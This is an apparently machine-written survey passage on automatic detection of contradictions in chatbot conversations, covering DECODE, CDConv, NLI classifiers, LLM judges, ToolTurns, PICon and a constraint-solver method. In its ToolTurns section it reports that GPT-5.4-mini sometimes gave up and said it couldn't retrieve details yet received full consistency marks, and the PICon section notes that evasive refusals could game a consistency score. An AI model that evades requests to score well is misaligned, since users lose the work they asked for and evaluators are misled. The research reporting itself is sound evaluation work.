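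Which figure is realistic depends on whether the "Bot" category includes the confirmed contradictions. If it does, some of the 22.9% are correct detections and the true false-alarm rate is lower. Nie and colleagues don't specify this, but another of their results allows a check. They ran the same detector on the chatbots' turns in the unedited conversations, which contain 8,933 turns and 381 contradictions, and measured a precision of 23.9%. If the chatbots wrote half of the turns, about 8.5% of their turns were contradictions. The formula then gives a precision of 23% if "Bot" excludes the confirmed contradictions and 28% if it includes them. The first is closer to the measured value, so 22.9% seems to be a false-alarm rate.

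At a prevalence of 5%, the lower precision of about 15% is the relevant one, because a detector for chatbots has to read text written by chatbots. The measured precision was higher because contradictions were more common in those conversations, probably in part because of the goading. Some of the false alarms may be contradictions that not all the annotators saw, so 15% is a little low.

The problem grows as models improve. At a prevalence of 1%, the same detector would have a precision of about 3%. To be right half the time, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.75%, a thirtieth of the measured one. Long conversations add to the difficulty because the detector takes a maximum over more and more pairs. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a reply with 14 earlier replies behind it would trigger one with a probability of:

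1 − 0.99^14 ≈ 0.13

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful for comparing chatbots. The detector in the study ranked the bots fairly well. Its average score correlated at 0.81 with the share of turns that people marked as contradictory, although the scores were several times higher than those shares. False alarms also do little harm when a chatbot has several candidate replies and can use another one, as in the re-ranking that Nie and colleagues tried.

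### Replies that depend on the question

Comparing replies in pairs fails when a reply makes sense only alongside the question it answers. In an example from *CDConv*, the user asks which animals the chatbot likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it says that it dislikes cats and likes all the others. Without the questions, the first reply doesn't show whether the chatbot likes or dislikes cats, so a detector that sees only the replies can't reliably identify the contradiction. Such a detector can also flag a contradiction where there is none. The replies "I love to eat rice!" and "I dislike!" seem inconsistent, but both answer questions about noodles.

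The benchmark has 11,660 Chinese conversations, each with two user messages and two replies from the chatbot EVA or PLATO. The researchers read 200 longer conversations with these bots and found roughly one contradiction in every 30 turns. That was too few to build a benchmark from, so they wrote programs that imitated the user behavior most likely to provoke contradictions. Asking "Do you know...?" about something the user had already mentioned made EVA contradict the conversation history in 62% of its replies and PLATO in 43%. A short, empty message such as "Emm" made PLATO confuse the speakers' roles 27% of the time, typically by answering its own question as though it were the user.

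Two annotators labeled each conversation, and a third settled disagreements. They found 4,351 contradictions. About 70% conflicted with the conversation history, 18% were role confusions, and 12% were within a single reply, such as a chatbot answering "No, I only have a daughter" when asked whether it had children.

The researchers then tried three ways of giving the text to a detector. The first used only the two chatbot replies, and the second all four messages as one text. The third, which they call hierarchical, used three classifiers in sequence. The first looked for a contradiction within the reply, the next for role confusion and the last for a conflict with the history, and each received only as much of the conversation as its category needed. The results for RoBERTa were:

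| Input | Accuracy, contradiction or not | F1, within one reply | F1, role confusion | F1, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chatbot replies | 75.7% | 29.1 | 46.5 | 63.4 |
| All four messages | 78.6% | 28.8 | 43.3 | 70.9 |
| Hierarchical | 80.4% | 33.0 | 48.1 | 71.0 |

Adding the user's messages helped most with detecting conflicts with the history, as the example about cats would suggest. It slightly hurt the detection of role confusion, perhaps because the user's first message is irrelevant there and adds noise. Even the hierarchical detector was poor at finding role confusion and contradictions within a reply, for which it had fewer training examples. It also missed contradictions that take some arithmetic to notice, such as when a chatbot said that it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8:30 to 6:30.

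On CDConv, reading the whole conversation worked better than comparing replies, the reverse of DECODE's result on chatbot conversations. Three features of the CDConv experiment help reconcile the two findings. Chatbots wrote both the contradictory and the consistent replies, so the style of the last message is a weaker clue to whether it is contradictory. The test conversations came from the same collection as the training ones, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether the detector relied on a shortcut like the one in DECODE. Each conversation also has only four messages, which leaves little irrelevant history to interfere with detection.

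In *I hea- umm think that's what they say*, Ek, Noble and colleagues collected about 14,000 human-written statements that the last speaker in a transcript of spoken conversation would take to be true, take to be false or have no view on. Hierarchical models did better than models that read the dialogue as one text when the training and test statements came from the same mix of conversations. The single-text models did better when training used conversations between adults and testing used conversations between parents and young children. That is the opposite of what DECODE would predict, but the second test had only 287 statements from 17 dialogues. Neither design is clearly more robust in general, and the only safe way to choose is to test both on the kind of conversation the detector will check.

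### Detectors trained on people's contradictions

DECODE's outside test set has only 382 contradictions by chatbots, too few to train on. Sato and colleagues built a collection of chatbot replies with 10,503 contradictions for *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, and used it to test whether a detector trained on human-written contradictions can recognize a model's.

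They trained RoBERTa separately on DECODE and on the chatbots' replies, using 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 consistent examples each time. They then tested both detectors on 100 contradictory and 100 consistent replies from each of the eight chatbots. For each test, they removed that chatbot's replies and the test conversations from the second detector's training data, so it was always tested on a chatbot it had not been trained on.

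| Test | Trained on human-written contradictions | Trained on model-written contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues from DECODE | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Replies by each of the eight chatbots | 54.0–65.5% | 69.0–80.0% |
| Replies in two other collections of conversations | 52–68% | 64–82% |
| DECODE's conversations with chatbots | 74.9% | 78.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on all of these tests, so the detector trained on human-written contradictions was barely useful for some chatbots. Its lowest score was 54.0%, on Blenderbot 2. Training on model-written contradictions improved the results for every chatbot, including on conversations from other collections, where the questions were more ordinary.

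This seems to be partly because the chatbots' contradictions were vaguer than people's. Sato and colleagues found that one of the three workers had seen no contradiction in 51% of the contradictions that only the second detector found, compared with 43% of those that both detectors found. The second detector had evidently learned to notice some of the vaguer cases.

However, the test probably exaggerates the failure. The researchers selected the replies with an existing detector that was itself trained on DECODE. So even the consistent replies in the test are ones that such a detector rates as suspicious, and another detector with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. DECODE's own conversations with chatbots did not go through this selection, and on them the gap between the two detectors was only four points. A detector trained on all of DECODE, about twice as much data,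 scored 82.9% on these conversations, against 78.7% for the one trained on chatbots' replies. Sato and colleagues suggest that it did better because both DECODE's training data and these conversations involve people meeting for the first time. On the eight chatbots' selected replies, the extra data helped much less, and accuracy stayed between 56.5% and 71.5%.

The workers who labeled the replies also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47, which probably limits how well any detector could score. The transfer problem is real, but its size is uncertain, and so is whether a detector trained on these chatbots would work on current models. The researchers left ChatGPT out of the tests on other collections because it contradicted itself so rarely, and they acknowledge that their detector might miss newer models' contradictions.

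### What small detectors are for now

Small detectors are still used, mostly as a low-compute way to measure how well a chatbot keeps to a persona. *PICon* (2026), a method for questioning simulated characters, describes NLI classifiers and model judges as the two dominant ways of checking their consistency. *MoCoRP* (2025) notes that research using Dialogue NLI and DECODE has concentrated on personas. A typical measure adds 1 for each persona sentence that entails the reply and subtracts 1 for each that contradicts it. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses this score with an NLI model that is 84.1% accurate on Persona-Chat.

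Other researchers use small detectors because a model judge's overall score can hide contradictions. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *D-SMART*, argue that GPT-4 may give a high mark to a well-written reply that contradicts the user. They added a score from DeBERTa, another small model that they trained for NLI. With P_E and P_C as the probabilities that the history entails and contradicts a turn, the score is:

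score = ((P_E − P_C) + 1) / 2

A neutral turn scores 0.5. The researchers' memory system raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.594 to 0.692, and the share of turns entailed by the history from about 21% to 39%. However, a reply that gives a new recipe is neutral towards the earlier turns, while one that repeats an old recipe is entailed by them, so a model can raise its score by repeating itself without contradicting itself any less.

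*Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing models with people. It uses a DeBERTa model trained on dialogue NLI to check each utterance against the same speaker's utterances in the last five turns, and counts only contradictions that the DeBERTa model gives a probability of at least 0.7. The result goes into a score for naturalness, and a simulated conversation loses points for departing from the human score in either direction. Any false alarms that are equally common for people and models then cancel out. In DECODE, the false alarm rates were 5.5% for people's turns and 22.9% for chatbots', though that was a different detector with older chatbots. The five-turn window would also miss contradictions that appear after a long digression.

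Outside of personas, small NLI models have clearly fallen behind large language models. *CLASH* (2026) tested contradiction detection on collections of policy documents. A DeBERTa model reached F1 scores of 0.33 to 0.61, while a system that used large language models to check possible contradictions scored 0.84 to 0.92. A larger DeBERTa model with broader training gained only half a point out of 100 on the collection where the researchers tried it. The small model did worst on contradictions that depend on the rest of the document, because it judged each pair of sentences in isolation. Large models also had trouble when contradictions were rare. When the researchers gave them whole documents and asked for all the self-contradictions, the models found more than 90%, but fewer than 14% of their reports were right.

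Small models are still preferable in some settings because they are cheaper to run. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested lightweight checks for claims that conflict with supplied information. For dialogue, it recommends combining an NLI model with a measure of text similarity, or using the NLI model alone when missing an error is worse than a false alarm. The errors the NLI model missed were plausible details that fit the conversation, such as the wrong director for a film.

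Pairwise comparison is still used with large language models. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one to list, for each line of a conversation, the earlier lines that clearly conflict with it. The instructions limit the list to lines by the same speaker, so this check would catch the contradiction about the two eggs in Dana's lasagne but, like DECODE's detector, miss the one about the ham.

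## Language models and formal solvers as consistency checkers

The pairwise detectors miss the ham with melon in Dana's conversation because they never receive her first message. A language model can read the whole conversation, explain which statements conflict, and rewrite one of them. It can also ask a chatbot about the chatbot's earlier statements. When a conversation is about a database, such as a list of restaurants, a program called a constraint solver can do part of the checking with exact rules.

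### Judges trained to find and explain contradictions

The simplest method is to give a language model the conversation and ask whether it contains a contradiction. Wen and colleagues did this with open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which had to answer yes or no, then explain which statements conflicted and why. They then fine-tuned the smaller models, training them further on 4,839 dialogues with a contradiction and 4,820 without. The test set had 1,291 dialogues with a contradiction and 1,437 without. The dialogues averaged about 47 words.

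| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Good explanations before | Good explanations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 64.1% | 96.7% | 16.4% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 97.4% | 10.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 95.2% | 32.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.9% | 96.9% | 23.6% | 79.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.6% | not fine-tuned | 43.1% | not fine-tuned |

Before fine-tuning, the models failed in several ways. Llama 3 found 96% of the contradictions, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged more than 80% of the consistent dialogues. In the dialogue where a chatbot says it can't eat spicy food and later says it eats it every day, Vicuna found no contradiction. Llama 2 7B found one in the wrong place, between the chatbot's dislike of spicy food and its earlier recommendation of some spicy dishes, although one can recommend a dish without eating it. Some of the low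 scores may also be due to how the researchers classified the answers. They searched each reply for a list of phrases such as "does not contain a contradiction", and 14% of Vicuna's replies contained none of them.

The accuracy after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because of where the dialogues came from. ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory ones, while the consistent ones came from DailyDialog and Wizard of Wikipedia, two existing collections that the researchers assumed contained no contradictions. A model that had learned only to recognise ChatGPT's style could therefore have scored close to 100%. Nearly all the contradictory dialogues that the paper prints also share a plot, in which a person asks about an activity, the chatbot says that it dislikes it, the person praises it, and the chatbot enthusiastically agrees. The fine-tuned Mistral model's scores imply that it flagged at most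 about 2% of the dialogues from the existing collections, which would happen whether it was detecting contradictions or recognising the source.

The explanations are better evidence of skill, because a model can't point to the conflicting statements just by recognising ChatGPT's style. The researchers scored each explanation by its similarity to the one ChatGPT had written with the dialogue, using two automatic measures:

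S = BERTScore + 0.1 × BARTScore

BARTScore is negative, and values closer to zero are better. Mistral's average S was 0.88 − 0.33 = 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.93 − 0.16 = 0.77 after it. An explanation counted as good if S was above 0.65, a threshold the researchers chose because every explanation that people had called invalid in a sample of 200 scored below it. People also rated how well the explanations matched the reference on a scale from 0 to 2. The models averaged 0.8 to 1.2 before fine-tuning and 1.7 to 1.8 after it.

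The fine-tuned models seem to have learned to locate the kind of contradictions ChatGPT writes on request. But the test can't measure how often they would wrongly flag a consistent ChatGPT dialogue as contradictory. Measuring that would require consistent ChatGPT dialogues on the same topics, or a deletion test like the one Nie and colleagues used on DECODE.

Wen and colleagues also had the models repair the dialogues. They call it a direct edit when the model changes only the later of the two conflicting statements, and a joint edit when it changes both, along with any turns between them that no longer fit. For example, one speaker says "I don't like science experiments" and later calls physics experiments fascinating. The direct edit made the speaker interested only in practical uses of physics, while the joint edit gave the speaker that view from the start.

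The fine-tuned Mistral model found contradictions in 49% of the test dialogues before editing. After editing by 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it found them in 8 to 10% of dialogues when the editing models had not been fine-tuned, 5 to 8% when they had, and 4 to 5% when they also received the explanation. The drop suggests that the Mistral model was not relying only on ChatGPT's style, since the edited dialogues presumably still contained some of ChatGPT's text. However, the editing models may also have lowered the count by changing the style.

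### GPT-4 as an annotator

*SODA-EVAL* used GPT-4 to label 10,000 existing dialogues from SODA, the collection that GPT-3.5 wrote, instead of inventing faulty ones. GPT-4 read each response along with the earlier turns, listed any problems with a short explanation, and then rated the response from 1 to 5. This produced more than 120,000 labeled responses at just under one cent each, compared with the paper's estimate of 30 cents for a human annotator.

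GPT-4 also objected to things that weren't on the list of problems in its instructions, namely responses that assumed something nobody had mentioned, such as a romantic relationship, and responses that described an action. The researchers added categories for these objections so that others could filter them out.

GPT-4 found no problem in 75% of the responses and a coherence problem in about 7%. When the researchers read 100 dialogues themselves, they found coherence problems in 14%. The samples differ, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-4 missed half of the problems, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 7% figure.

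The annotators accepted 86% of GPT-4's reports, but they often disagreed about which ones were mistaken. The paper's opening example shows why they might. In that example, GPT-4 reported a contradiction because a woman worried that she wouldn't find a new job that paid as much as her current one, then said her current job didn't pay well. Both statements can be true, though they sound odd together.

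Five people also rated 100 responses, first without help and then with GPT-4's list of problems. The average correlation between one person's ratings and the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the mean rose from 0.73 to 0.82. People revised a rating only when GPT-4 had reported a problem, and they usually lowered it. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that such a list could help annotators notice more errors. But it could also have persuaded them to agree with GPT-4, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

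The researchers then used GPT-4's labels to train small open-weight models as evaluators. Training raised the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and those of the best model, Phi-3-mini, from 0.33 to 0.63, so Phi-3-mini's ratings accounted for about 40% of the variation in GPT-4's. The models' reports were mostly accurate, but they all missed many coherence and commonsense problems, as well as dull replies. Even excluding dull replies, Phi-3-mini gave a correct explanation for only 77% of the responses in which GPT-4 had found a problem.

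A model can also raise these scores by copying GPT-4's mistakes, because GPT-4 supplied both the training and test labels. On two older benchmarks, the training hardly changed Phi-3-mini's correlation, which went from 0.53 to 0.51 on one and from 0.35 to 0.36 on the other.

### Errors that nobody listed in advance

A judge with a fixed list of errors may overlook new ones, for example after a developer updates the chatbot. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) introduces SEEED, a system designed to find such errors. A language model first summarises the conversation, focusing on signs of an error in the last reply. Two small text models turn the conversation and the summary into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar cases. If a group matches no known type of error, the language model writes a definition for it. In one test, the researchers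 withheld the category "antisocial", and the system produced "disrespectful".

A quarter, half or three quarters of the error types were withheld during training. The table gives the accuracy on the withheld types. GPT-4o's prompt defined all the types but included examples only of those not withheld.

| Types withheld | SEEED, SODA dialogues | GPT-4o, SODA dialogues | SEEED, 2021 chatbots | GPT-4o, 2021 chatbots |
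|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 39% | 0% | 68% | 25% |
| Half | 30% | 19% | 62% | 42% |
| Three quarters | 32% | 31% | 50% | 49% |

SEEED had a large advantage when few types were withheld, but its advantage on the withheld types disappeared when most were. GPT-4o often confused commonsense contradictions with replies that made no sense, because their definitions overlap.

The test also covers less than the name "error discovery" suggests. Every conversation in it ended with a faulty reply, so neither system had to decide whether there was an error. Each faulty reply had only one label, and SEEED needed the total number of error types in advance. SEEED could therefore help a developer sort replies already known to be faulty, but Petrak and colleagues have not shown that it can find them among good ones.

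### Facts that came from a tool

When an assistant can search the web or query a database, its conversation history includes facts that neither participant supplied. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested whether such facts stay the same throughout a conversation. Nine models each handled 2,620 conversations with a language model playing the user. Each conversation had an initial request and two follow-ups.

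The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss, received the full dialogue, including tool calls. Its instructions were to list the facts that came from tools, follow each one through the conversation, and quote both statements wherever two conflicted. It then gave a consistency score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. An assistant could misread a fact and still get full marks if it repeated the misreading, for example by always giving a price as 14 euros when the tool had returned 40. A conversation that never reused a fact from a tool also scored 1.

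High scores are unsurprising under rules like these. The nine models' average consistency scores ranged from 0.84 for GLM-5.2 to 0.92 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini fulfilled only 56% of the requests, the second-lowest share, while GLM-5.2 fulfilled 68%, the second-highest. Consistency and success were essentially unrelated across the models, with a rank correlation of about −0.1. GPT-5.4-mini used tools least and sometimes gave up instead of answering. In one conversation about a Samsung phone, it responded to each of the user's three requests by saying that it couldn't retrieve the details. The judge gave it full marks for consistency, although it had fulfilled none of the requests.

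The judge's quality scores agreed moderately with a person's ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. That figure covers consistency and four other qualities, such as relevance and efficiency, so it doesn't show how reliable the consistency score is by itself.

A second judge decided whether each request had succeeded, based only on the part of the conversation about that request. In one case, a tool had reported that a user's wallet held 2.5 ether and 3,000 units of another currency. The user then asked for a breakdown, and a different tool returned an empty list. The assistant repeated the earlier figures, and the judge classified them as invented. Gholami and colleagues note that the assistant had not made up the numbers, though its answer may have been wrong because it left the conflict between the two tools unresolved.

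The conversation history matters for other judges too. On six scripted conversations, Shil and Samui found that GPT-4o averaged 47.8 as a judge when given single turns and 60.4 when given the history.

### Asking the chatbot again

A checker can provoke contradictions by asking a chatbot about something it has already said, whereas a judge that only reads conversations has to wait for them to appear. *Addressing Inquiries about History* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) automated this for four chatbots. Two chatbots talked to each other for up to 15 turns. After each message by the chatbot under test, a program extracted details such as names, places and dates. If the chatbot wrote "I would love to visit New York next year", a second program turned "New York" into the question "Where would you like to visit next year?" The chatbot answered, and an NLI model compared the answer with the original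 message, with a contradiction score above 0.15 counted as a contradiction.

By this measure, Blender contradicted itself in about 43% of its answers and Plato in about 25%, with DialoGPT and DialoFlow in between. Each chatbot's rate hardly changed with its conversation partner. Three experts who had tried to make the chatbots contradict themselves ranked all four in the same order. The method therefore seems good for comparing chatbots, though four is a small sample. The percentages are a poor guide to contradiction rates in ordinary conversation because the questions provoked contradictions, and the low threshold probably produced some false alarms.

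The method also has limitations. The program would extract "Italy" from the assistant's turn 2 in Dana's conversation and ask where tomatoes come from. If the assistant repeated the mistake, it would pass because its answers were consistent. The program would probably never ask about the eggs, because "egg" isn't a name, a place or a date. The NLI model also received the answer without the question, so it could misread short answers, as in the CDConv example about liking cats.

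*PICon* uses language models to question simulated people, such as the simulated patients used to train doctors. It asks 10 questions about topics like age, work and family, then 40 follow-ups that each build on earlier answers, and finally the first 10 again. In an illustrative interview, a simulated professor first claims to work full-time at Berkeley and later to be a part-time adjunct. The professor's year of birth also changes from 1983 to 1967. *PICon* uses a search engine to find evidence about claims that can be checked externally, such as whether the university offers a certain course. Another model compares each answer with everything said before it, so it can in principle detect conflicts that involve three or more statements.

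A simulated person could avoid contradictions by refusing to answer, so the score for internal consistency combines two shares. S_coop is the share of questions that get a real answer. S_nc is the share of answers, counted after the first real one, that contradict nothing said before:

IC = 2 × S_coop × S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

Suppose one simulated person answers only 10 of 50 questions and never contradicts itself. Its score is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or 0.33. Another answers every question but contradicts itself in 5 of the 49 turns after the first, and scores 0.95. The formula prevents evasive answers from earning a high score, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate contradictions.

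*PICon* compared eight groups of simulated people with 63 real ones. No simulated group matched the real people on a combined measure of internal consistency, agreement with outside facts, and stability of answers to repeated questions. The two groups that used fine-tuned models did worst, but each simulated group had only ten members.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* has a judge write multiple-choice questions about a character's backstory and check the model's answers against the correct ones. This tests whether the model's answers match the backstory, but not whether its statements in the conversation are consistent with each other.

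All of these methods test what a model says when asked directly. Kruthof found that models could restate a research brief's constraints almost perfectly while violating them in their proposals. An assistant might likewise say, when asked, that Dana is a vegetarian and still recommend the ham for her.

### Turning a booking into a puzzle

A constraint satisfaction problem resembles a sudoku. It has blanks to fill, a limited set of values for each blank, and rules about which values can appear together. A solver finds every way of filling the blanks that obeys all the rules. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, used this idea to check conversations in which a user looks for a restaurant in a database. ("TOD" stands for task-oriented dialogue.)

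GPT-4o first marks the details in the conversation, such as the type of food and the price range, and these become the blanks. The program then applies six kinds of rule:

- A value must be of the right type, so "north" can't be a kind of food.
- Mentions of the same detail must match.
- Alternatives listed in one message must differ.
- If a message says that no restaurant fits a description, the database must contain none.
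- If a message implies that such a restaurant exists, there must be at least one.
- If a message gives a number of restaurants, the database must contain exactly that many.

If the conversation as written is among the solutions, it is consistent. Otherwise, the program finds the closest solution and reports the differences as corrections.

Their main example has three restaurants. Taberna is Spanish and cheap, Espana is Spanish and moderately priced, and Beirut is Lebanese and cheap. In a shortened version of the dialogue, the user asks for Spanish food, and the system says that three restaurants serve it. The user then asks for a cheap Spanish restaurant, and the system suggests Beirut, which is cheap but Lebanese.

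The eight details can be worked through by hand. All four mentions of food must match, and so must both mentions of price. If the food is Spanish, the count must be two, and the suggestion must be Taberna if the price is cheap or Espana if it is moderate. If the food is Lebanese, the count must be one and the suggestion must be Beirut, which is cheap. That leaves three solutions:

| Detail | As written | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
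|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food the user asks for | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Lebanese |
| Number of restaurants | three | two | two | one |
| Food they serve | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Lebanese |
| Price the user wants | cheap | cheap | moderate | cheap |
| Food the user asks for again | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Lebanese |
| Suggested restaurant | Beirut | Taberna | Espana | Beirut |
| Its price | cheap | cheap | moderate | cheap |
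| Its food | Lebanese | Spanish | Spanish | Lebanese |
| Changes needed | – | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Solution A needs the fewest changes, so the program would correct "three" to "two", "Beirut" to "Taberna" and the last "Lebanese" to "Spanish". However, the program only counts changes. If the user had mentioned Spanish food once instead of twice, solution C would also need three changes, and the program could just as well rewrite the user's request as correct the system. A practical version would have to leave the user's words unchanged.

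Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection of booking and travel conversations. They made half of them inconsistent by randomly changing details, so random guessing would score 50%. Using the collection's own labels for the details, the method classified 91.6% of the conversations correctly. When it checked each turn separately, accuracy fell to 79.0%, so a good part of the evidence comes from comparing turns. When GPT-4o labeled the details instead, accuracy was 75.9%, and the researchers attribute most of the errors to that step. With so few conversations, the margin of error on the 75.9% is about eight points either way. Accuracy may be lower on untidier conversations, because the researchers had removed about 10% of the original dialogues as inconsistent, partly based on the solver's output.

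They also used the solver to test language models. They blanked out the details in 950 conversations and asked four models from 2024 or earlier to fill them in from the database. GPT-4o and o1 did best, but only 14% of their conversations obeyed every rule. Labruna and Magnini (2024), in *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, had found 15% in an earlier version of the experiment.

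Requiring every blank in a conversation to be right is a strict measure. Conversations had about ten blanks on average, and a model that independently got each one right 82% of the time would get only 14% of conversations entirely right. The models did worse than that on single blanks, matching the closest solution on about 42% of them, so their errors must have been concentrated in some conversations. They had the most trouble with rules that involve the database, especially the one about exact numbers. Without the database rules, the best share of fully consistent conversations would have been 23%. The paper's breakdown by number of solutions covers only 744 of the 950 conversations. If the others had no solution, the models' success rate on the solvable ones was closer to 18%. Newer models would probably do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

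The solver applies its rules exactly, but a person or a model must first decide which details the rules connect. If a user asks for Spanish food and later switches to Lebanese, the rules should not require the two requests to match. If the user asks for something cheap and later for a restaurant that can't be cheap, without withdrawing the first request, the assistant should point out the conflict. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly checks the model's replies and doesn't specifically model such user-side conflicts.

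The solver is also limited to the rules and database it receives. It could catch the mistake about Dana's ice cream only if someone added a rule that frozen food needs a freezer, and every other piece of everyday knowledge that a conversation might depend on would need a similar rule.

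## Why people notice commonsense contradictions that models miss

A person who reads the assistant's advice about Dana's ice cream supplies the missing fact, that ice cream melts outside a freezer, without noticing that it was missing. The earlier and later turns can both be true, but not together with that fact. Commonsense facts like this usually have exceptions, though, so new information can remove the contradiction. If Dana adds that she owns a cool box full of dry ice, the advice makes sense again. It is much harder to think of a remark that would reconcile "the recipe contains no egg" with "beat in the recipe's two eggs".

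Finch and colleagues (2023) printed two conversations that show how much a reader may have to infer to notice a contradiction. In one, a chatbot says that it hasn't heard of the singer Doja Cat and asks whether she has any albums. The user recommends her latest, *Planet Her*. In its next reply, the chatbot calls the album amazing and praises its distinct sound. To see a contradiction, a reader has to assume that a person who has never heard of a singer hasn't listened to her albums, that nobody can judge how an album sounds without hearing it, and that the chatbot had no time to play the album between the two messages. The same statements would be consistent in an exchange of letters, because the writer could have listened to the album before replying. ChatGPT-3.5 found no contradiction and judged that the chatbot was only expressing a positive opinion about an album.

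In the other conversation, a user has no trip planned but may go somewhere soon. The chatbot replies that the user will love it and adds, "Have a wonderful trip!" A wish is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it can't contradict anything, but this one doesn't fit what the user said. The missing premise is that people say this to someone who is about to leave. ChatGPT described the reply as polite and friendly, and added that it is common to wish people a good trip before they have planned one.

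The wish is a commonsense contradiction under the researchers' instructions, which include unfounded assumptions in that category. The praise for the album is a self-contradiction because that label includes anything extremely implausible given what the same speaker has said, so unstated premises matter for self-contradictions too.

### ChatGPT-3.5 against two people

These cases come from a comparison on 108 of the ABC-Eval conversations, which contained 1,634 chatbot replies that annotators had labeled twice. ChatGPT received one reply at a time, along with the preceding turns, a question about one kind of error, and a definition. It wrote out its reasoning and then answered yes or no. The researchers rewrote the annotators' instructions because ChatGPT misunderstood parts of them, and the examples that had helped people made ChatGPT perform worse.

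Finch and colleagues scored ChatGPT against each of the two sets of human labels and averaged the results. The human score is the F1 of one set against the other. For self-contradictions, they also ran a small detector trained on DECODE.

| Kind of contradiction | F1, ChatGPT-3.5 | F1, DECODE detector | F1, between people | Replies ChatGPT flagged | Replies people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
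| Commonsense | 34.9 | – | 55.6 | 219 | 333 |
| Self | 20.7 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 250 | 101 |
| Partner | 18.6 | – | 48.8 | 79 | 151 |

People did better than ChatGPT on all three. ChatGPT reported two and a half times as many self-contradictions as people did, and only about one in seven of those reports was right. But it found only about one in seven partner contradictions.

In 2023, people were better than ChatGPT at noticing commonsense contradictions, but their lead was larger for self-contradictions and for partner contradictions, in which a chatbot contradicts the user. ChatGPT's F1 was 63% of the human score for commonsense contradictions, 47% for self-contradictions and 38% for partner contradictions. On commonsense contradictions, people's accuracy was 82% and ChatGPT's was 78%, a difference that was statistically significant against only one of the two sets of labels. For the other eight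 behaviors in the study, which ranged from false facts to a lack of empathy, people's lead in accuracy was significant against both.

Finch and colleagues also had little to compare ChatGPT with, because they knew of no classifier for commonsense or partner contradictions. The closest was ACCENT, a 2023 metric by Ghazarian and colleagues. It uses one model to extract events from a dialogue and another to generate commonsense knowledge, then scores a reply by how similar the two outputs are. The score is continuous, so using ACCENT to decide whether a reply contradicts common sense would require choosing a threshold.

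To find out why ChatGPT disagreed with people, the researchers read its reasoning in 40 such cases per behavior. The most common fault, in 23% of cases, was what they call inexperience, a lack of wisdom about human life, which they illustrate with the good wishes for the unplanned trip. ChatGPT forgot something from the history in 14% of cases and stretched the definition in another 14%. It overlooked part of a reply in 9% and confused the order of the conversation in 8%. It misjudged whether two things can go together, as with the album, in 4%, and confused the speakers in another 4%. In one case of confused speakers, the user had said that life was returning to normal after the pandemic, but ChatGPT attributed this to the chatbot and then judged that the chatbot had contradicted it.

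The faults in following the conversation add up to 35%, and those in understanding the world add up to 37%. ChatGPT seems to have lost track of what people had said about as often as it misunderstood ordinary life. But the percentages combine all nine behaviors, so they don't show how often inexperience caused a missed contradiction.

The categories also overlap. In the paper's example of forgetting, a user mentions a younger brother, and the chatbot later asks whether the user is older than the brother. ChatGPT did not label this as repetition, explaining that nobody had answered the question. It may have forgotten the word "younger" or failed to infer that someone with a younger brother is the older sibling, and its explanation is weak evidence for either.

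### How well people agree with each other

Two people agreed only moderately on which replies contained commonsense contradictions, with an F1 of 55.6. Their labels differed on 18% of the 1,634 replies, or about 296. Together, these published scores imply that both people flagged about 185 replies, which is only 38% of the 481 that at least one of them flagged. The resulting kappa is about 0.44, compared with 0.41 for self-contradictions and 0.43 for partner contradictions.

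The researchers' definition requires that a vast majority of people would reject a reply, and two labels per reply are too few to establish that. Presumably, some of the disagreements arose because one annotator missed something, and others involve replies that would also divide a larger group.

The human score measures how well one person predicts another, and a model can exceed it. A program that flagged exactly the 185 replies that both people flagged would score 71 against each of them. It would beat the human score without any extra information, because it would leave out the replies that only one person flagged.

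The choice of test cases can also favor people. For example, DECODE's test set includes a contradiction only if every human checker caught it, so people will do very well on the set.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selecting questions by human performance can raise the human score. The researchers wrote questions meant to be easy for people and gave each one to four people, who worked with only pen and paper or a plain notepad. Individual answers were correct 80.3% of the time across the 315 candidate questions. Selection alone raised this to 90.8% when the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of the four had solved. A reviewer attributed nearly all the wrong answers to human error rather than faulty questions. People, like models, sometimes accept false premises. When one question asked about an event that never happened,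 three of the four people named a real treaty.

### GPT-4o and the conflicting map

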